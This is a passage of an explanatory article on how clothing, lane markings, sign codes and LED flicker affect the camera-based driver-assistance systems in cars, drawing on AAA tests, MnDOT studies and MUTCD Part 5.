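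In daylight, the Accord began braking at about 11.5 metres for both sets of clothes, so its software can recognise a person in the same outfit. The problem at night is probably that headlights make the strips look like very bright bands against a much darker body. Optimising clothing for cameras at night would require simulating this effect, because a pattern printed in ordinary ink is hard to see on an unlit road.

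In 2019, AAA ran the same night-time test on older versions of these four cars, and all 16 runs ended in a collision at about full speed. The newer cars avoided a collision in 12 of 20 runs with the mannequin in ordinary clothes. Better sensors and software therefore made far more difference than the clothing did. Anyone who had optimised a raincoat's pattern for the 2019 cars would have found quite different systems in the newer cars six years later.

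### Lane markings

Lane-keeping systems steer a car by the painted lines, and some road authorities have started to change the lines to suit these systems. Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues tested several such changes for the Minnesota Department of Transportation (*Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, 2024). They used a closed course and a highway in Texas, a stretch of experimental markings in Minnesota, and 37 sites around Minneapolis.

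In Minnesota, researchers used a test version of a Mobileye camera, at the time the most common driver-assistance sensor in new cars, to record how confidently it detected each line and how far ahead. They also drove four 2022 cars from Ford, Tesla and Toyota through the Minneapolis sites, steering as little as possible, and noted what went wrong.

| Change to the markings | Camera measurements | Behaviour of the four cars |
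|---|---|---|
| Lines 6 inches wide (15 cm) instead of 4 (10 cm) | No significant gain on the road; worse by day on the closed course | No difference |
| Longer stripes relative to the gaps | Detected from further away | No difference |
| Black stripe after each white one | Higher confidence, but no significant change in distance | No difference |
| Brighter, better-maintained paint | Detected from further away | Fewer lost lines |
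| Dotted line across an exit ramp | Car kept a steadier position | Less drifting towards the ramp |

The dotted lines had the clearest practical benefit. Without them, cars often drifted towards a ramp or turning lane, and some drove into it. But dotted lines meant for turning traffic can also mislead cars going straight on. At some large intersections, these cars tried to follow the lines, and the driver had to take over.

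MnDOT's summary, *Pavement Markings to Support Automated Vehicles* (2025), reports that in the cars "the system either worked or not." A car is therefore a poor instrument for comparing two good markings. If both are easy enough to follow, the car stays in its lane with either, and any difference between them shows only when glare, rain or wear makes the markings harder to follow.

#### Does width help?

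It is easy to credit the wrong feature in a road test. With the experimental markings, much of the apparent benefit of width may have come from fresh paint. The camera detected new 6-inch lines from further away than old 4-inch lines, but detection also improved substantially when a crew repainted one of the old lines at the same 4-inch width.

Earlier studies found more benefit from wide lines, mostly in difficult conditions. Pike and colleagues describe a closed-course study in which 6-inch lines helped somewhat when visibility was poor. The American Traffic Safety Services Association, a trade body, paid for that study. The supplier Potters Industries sponsored *Effects of Pavement Marking Characteristics on Machine Vision Technology*, an early study of width, colour and reflectivity. Both sponsors had a commercial interest in the results, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

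Pike and colleagues still recommend that Minnesota consider 6-inch lines, though they say their research is not conclusive. They expect a worn wide line to be easier to detect than a worn narrow one, but had no worn 6-inch lines to test.

The case for longer stripes is stronger. Minnesota paints 10-foot stripes with 40-foot gaps, so paint covers 20% of the line. Pike and colleagues recommend 12.5-foot stripes with 37.5-foot gaps, which raises the share to 25%. The pattern still repeats every 50 feet, so crews can switch to it when they next repaint, without resurfacing the road.

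Sunlight can matter more than any of these choices. In a European study that Pike and colleagues review, lane-departure warnings worked 99% of the time on dry main roads, 92% on rainy nights and 50% when the car faced a very low sun. EuroRAP, a European road-safety programme, has recommended lines at least 15 cm wide with minimum levels of reflectivity in dry and wet conditions, so that cameras can detect them.

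### Rules for roads that cameras use

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the US national standard for signs, signals and road markings, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*. The 11th edition, published in December 2023, has a new Part 5 on automated vehicles. This edition was the first US regulatory standard to advise agencies on preparing roads for automated vehicles, according to the Maryland Department of Transportation's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2024).

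Part 5 suggests but does not require lines at least 6 inches wide, dotted lines along ramps, stripes and gaps of uniform length, and dark contrast markings on pale road surfaces. In 2020 FHWA proposed requiring 6-inch lines on motorways and most other fast roads, but it later dropped the requirement. Pike and colleagues report that agencies objected to the cost and that some commenters thought the research too thin. Some agencies said they might stop marking some minor roads, which could have caused more crashes than the wider lines prevented.

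A revision followed in December 2025. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* lists one technical correction to Part 5, which clarifies where the dotted lines at ramps should run.

#### Codes that only cameras can read

A road authority could also add a machine-readable code to each sign. The Texas version of Part 5, TxDOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2025), allows this but requires that the graphic "shall not be visible to the human eye" and that the sign remain just as clear to people. Unlike most of Part 5, this is a binding standard for any agency that uses such codes.

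The rule excludes ordinary QR codes and AprilTags. A code printed in ink visible only in infrared could comply, but colour cameras often have a filter that blocks infrared, so many existing cars would need a different camera as well as a decoder.

It's unclear whether an optimised pattern would count as one of these graphics. If it did, the rule would exclude the printed sign borders and coloured grids described earlier, since both are visible. The faint changes that raised accuracy in edited photographs might comply, but they would probably be lost in printing or at a distance. The manual covers only devices that control traffic, so a bus company could still put a visible pattern on its buses.

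#### Flickering signs

Under Part 5, agencies should also consider the refresh rate of LED signs and traffic lights. Many LEDs switch on and off too quickly for people to notice, but a camera with a short exposure can take a picture while they are off.

Suppose a sign flashes 100 times a second and is lit for a quarter of each cycle. Each cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, of which 7.5 are dark. A camera with an exposure of 1 millisecond records a blank sign whenever the whole exposure falls in the dark period, which happens in

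$$\frac{7.5 - 1}{10} = 65\%$$

of pictures. At 1,000 flashes a second, every exposure covers a full cycle and the camera always records some light. Part 5 doesn't specify a minimum rate. No surface pattern can correct this fault, because the message is missing from the picture before the vision model receives it.

### Optimised patterns in service

Some American roads already have markings adapted for cameras. Pike and colleagues mention 13 miles of motorway in Georgia with markings designed for the sensors in automated vehicles. They also report that California stopped using certain raised lane markers on state highways after consulting Tesla and Google. Engineers based these changes on experience and road tests rather than calculating them from a model's errors.

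None of the road, vehicle and clothing studies above tested a gradient-optimised pattern, and none of the standards provides for one. The papers that introduced such patterns report only experiments. A company could be using one without saying so publicly, most plausibly in its own warehouse.

If a pattern went into service, tests with complete cars could reveal problems that laboratory tests would miss. A researcher with a downloaded detector could not have predicted that reflective strips would stop two particular cars from braking. The result depended on the headlights, the camera's exposure, and the carmaker's own model and braking rules, and carmakers keep most of these details private.

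It is hard to tell how much of any result is due to the pattern, because the result also depends on what the car and driver do after detection. In AAA's daytime test, the Tesla detected the mannequin in ordinary clothes and gave a warning in all five runs, but it never applied the emergency brakes. It avoided three collisions only because the test driver lifted off the accelerator at the warning and the car slowed by itself.

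Crash records are even harder to interpret. Kidd and Spivey cite research in which pedestrian braking systems reduced police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%, with no benefit on unlit roads at night. Suppose a livery reduced collisions between cars and buses by the same proportion. A bus company could paint half its fleet at random and compare the two halves. If $r$ is the collision rate of patterned buses divided by that of plain ones, the number of collisions the plain buses would need to have for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

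$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(1+r)}{(1-r)^2}$$

For $r = 0.73$ this is 186 collisions. If each plain bus had one such collision every ten years, the company would need about 1,860 plain buses and as many patterned ones for a year. If the pattern worked on only a third of the cars, the overall reduction would be 9%, and the trial would need about ten times as many collisions.

The distance at which a car first warns of an object is a more practical measure, because a run can produce a number without a collision. It is also closer to what a pattern is supposed to improve. At night, AAA's Malibu warned at an average of 14.3 metres for high-visibility clothes, compared with 10.8 metres for ordinary ones in the four runs where it gave a warning. Yet the two earliest warnings for high-visibility clothes, at 15.8 and 18.1 metres, came in runs that ended in a collision, because the car didn't start braking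 until it was about 6 metres away.
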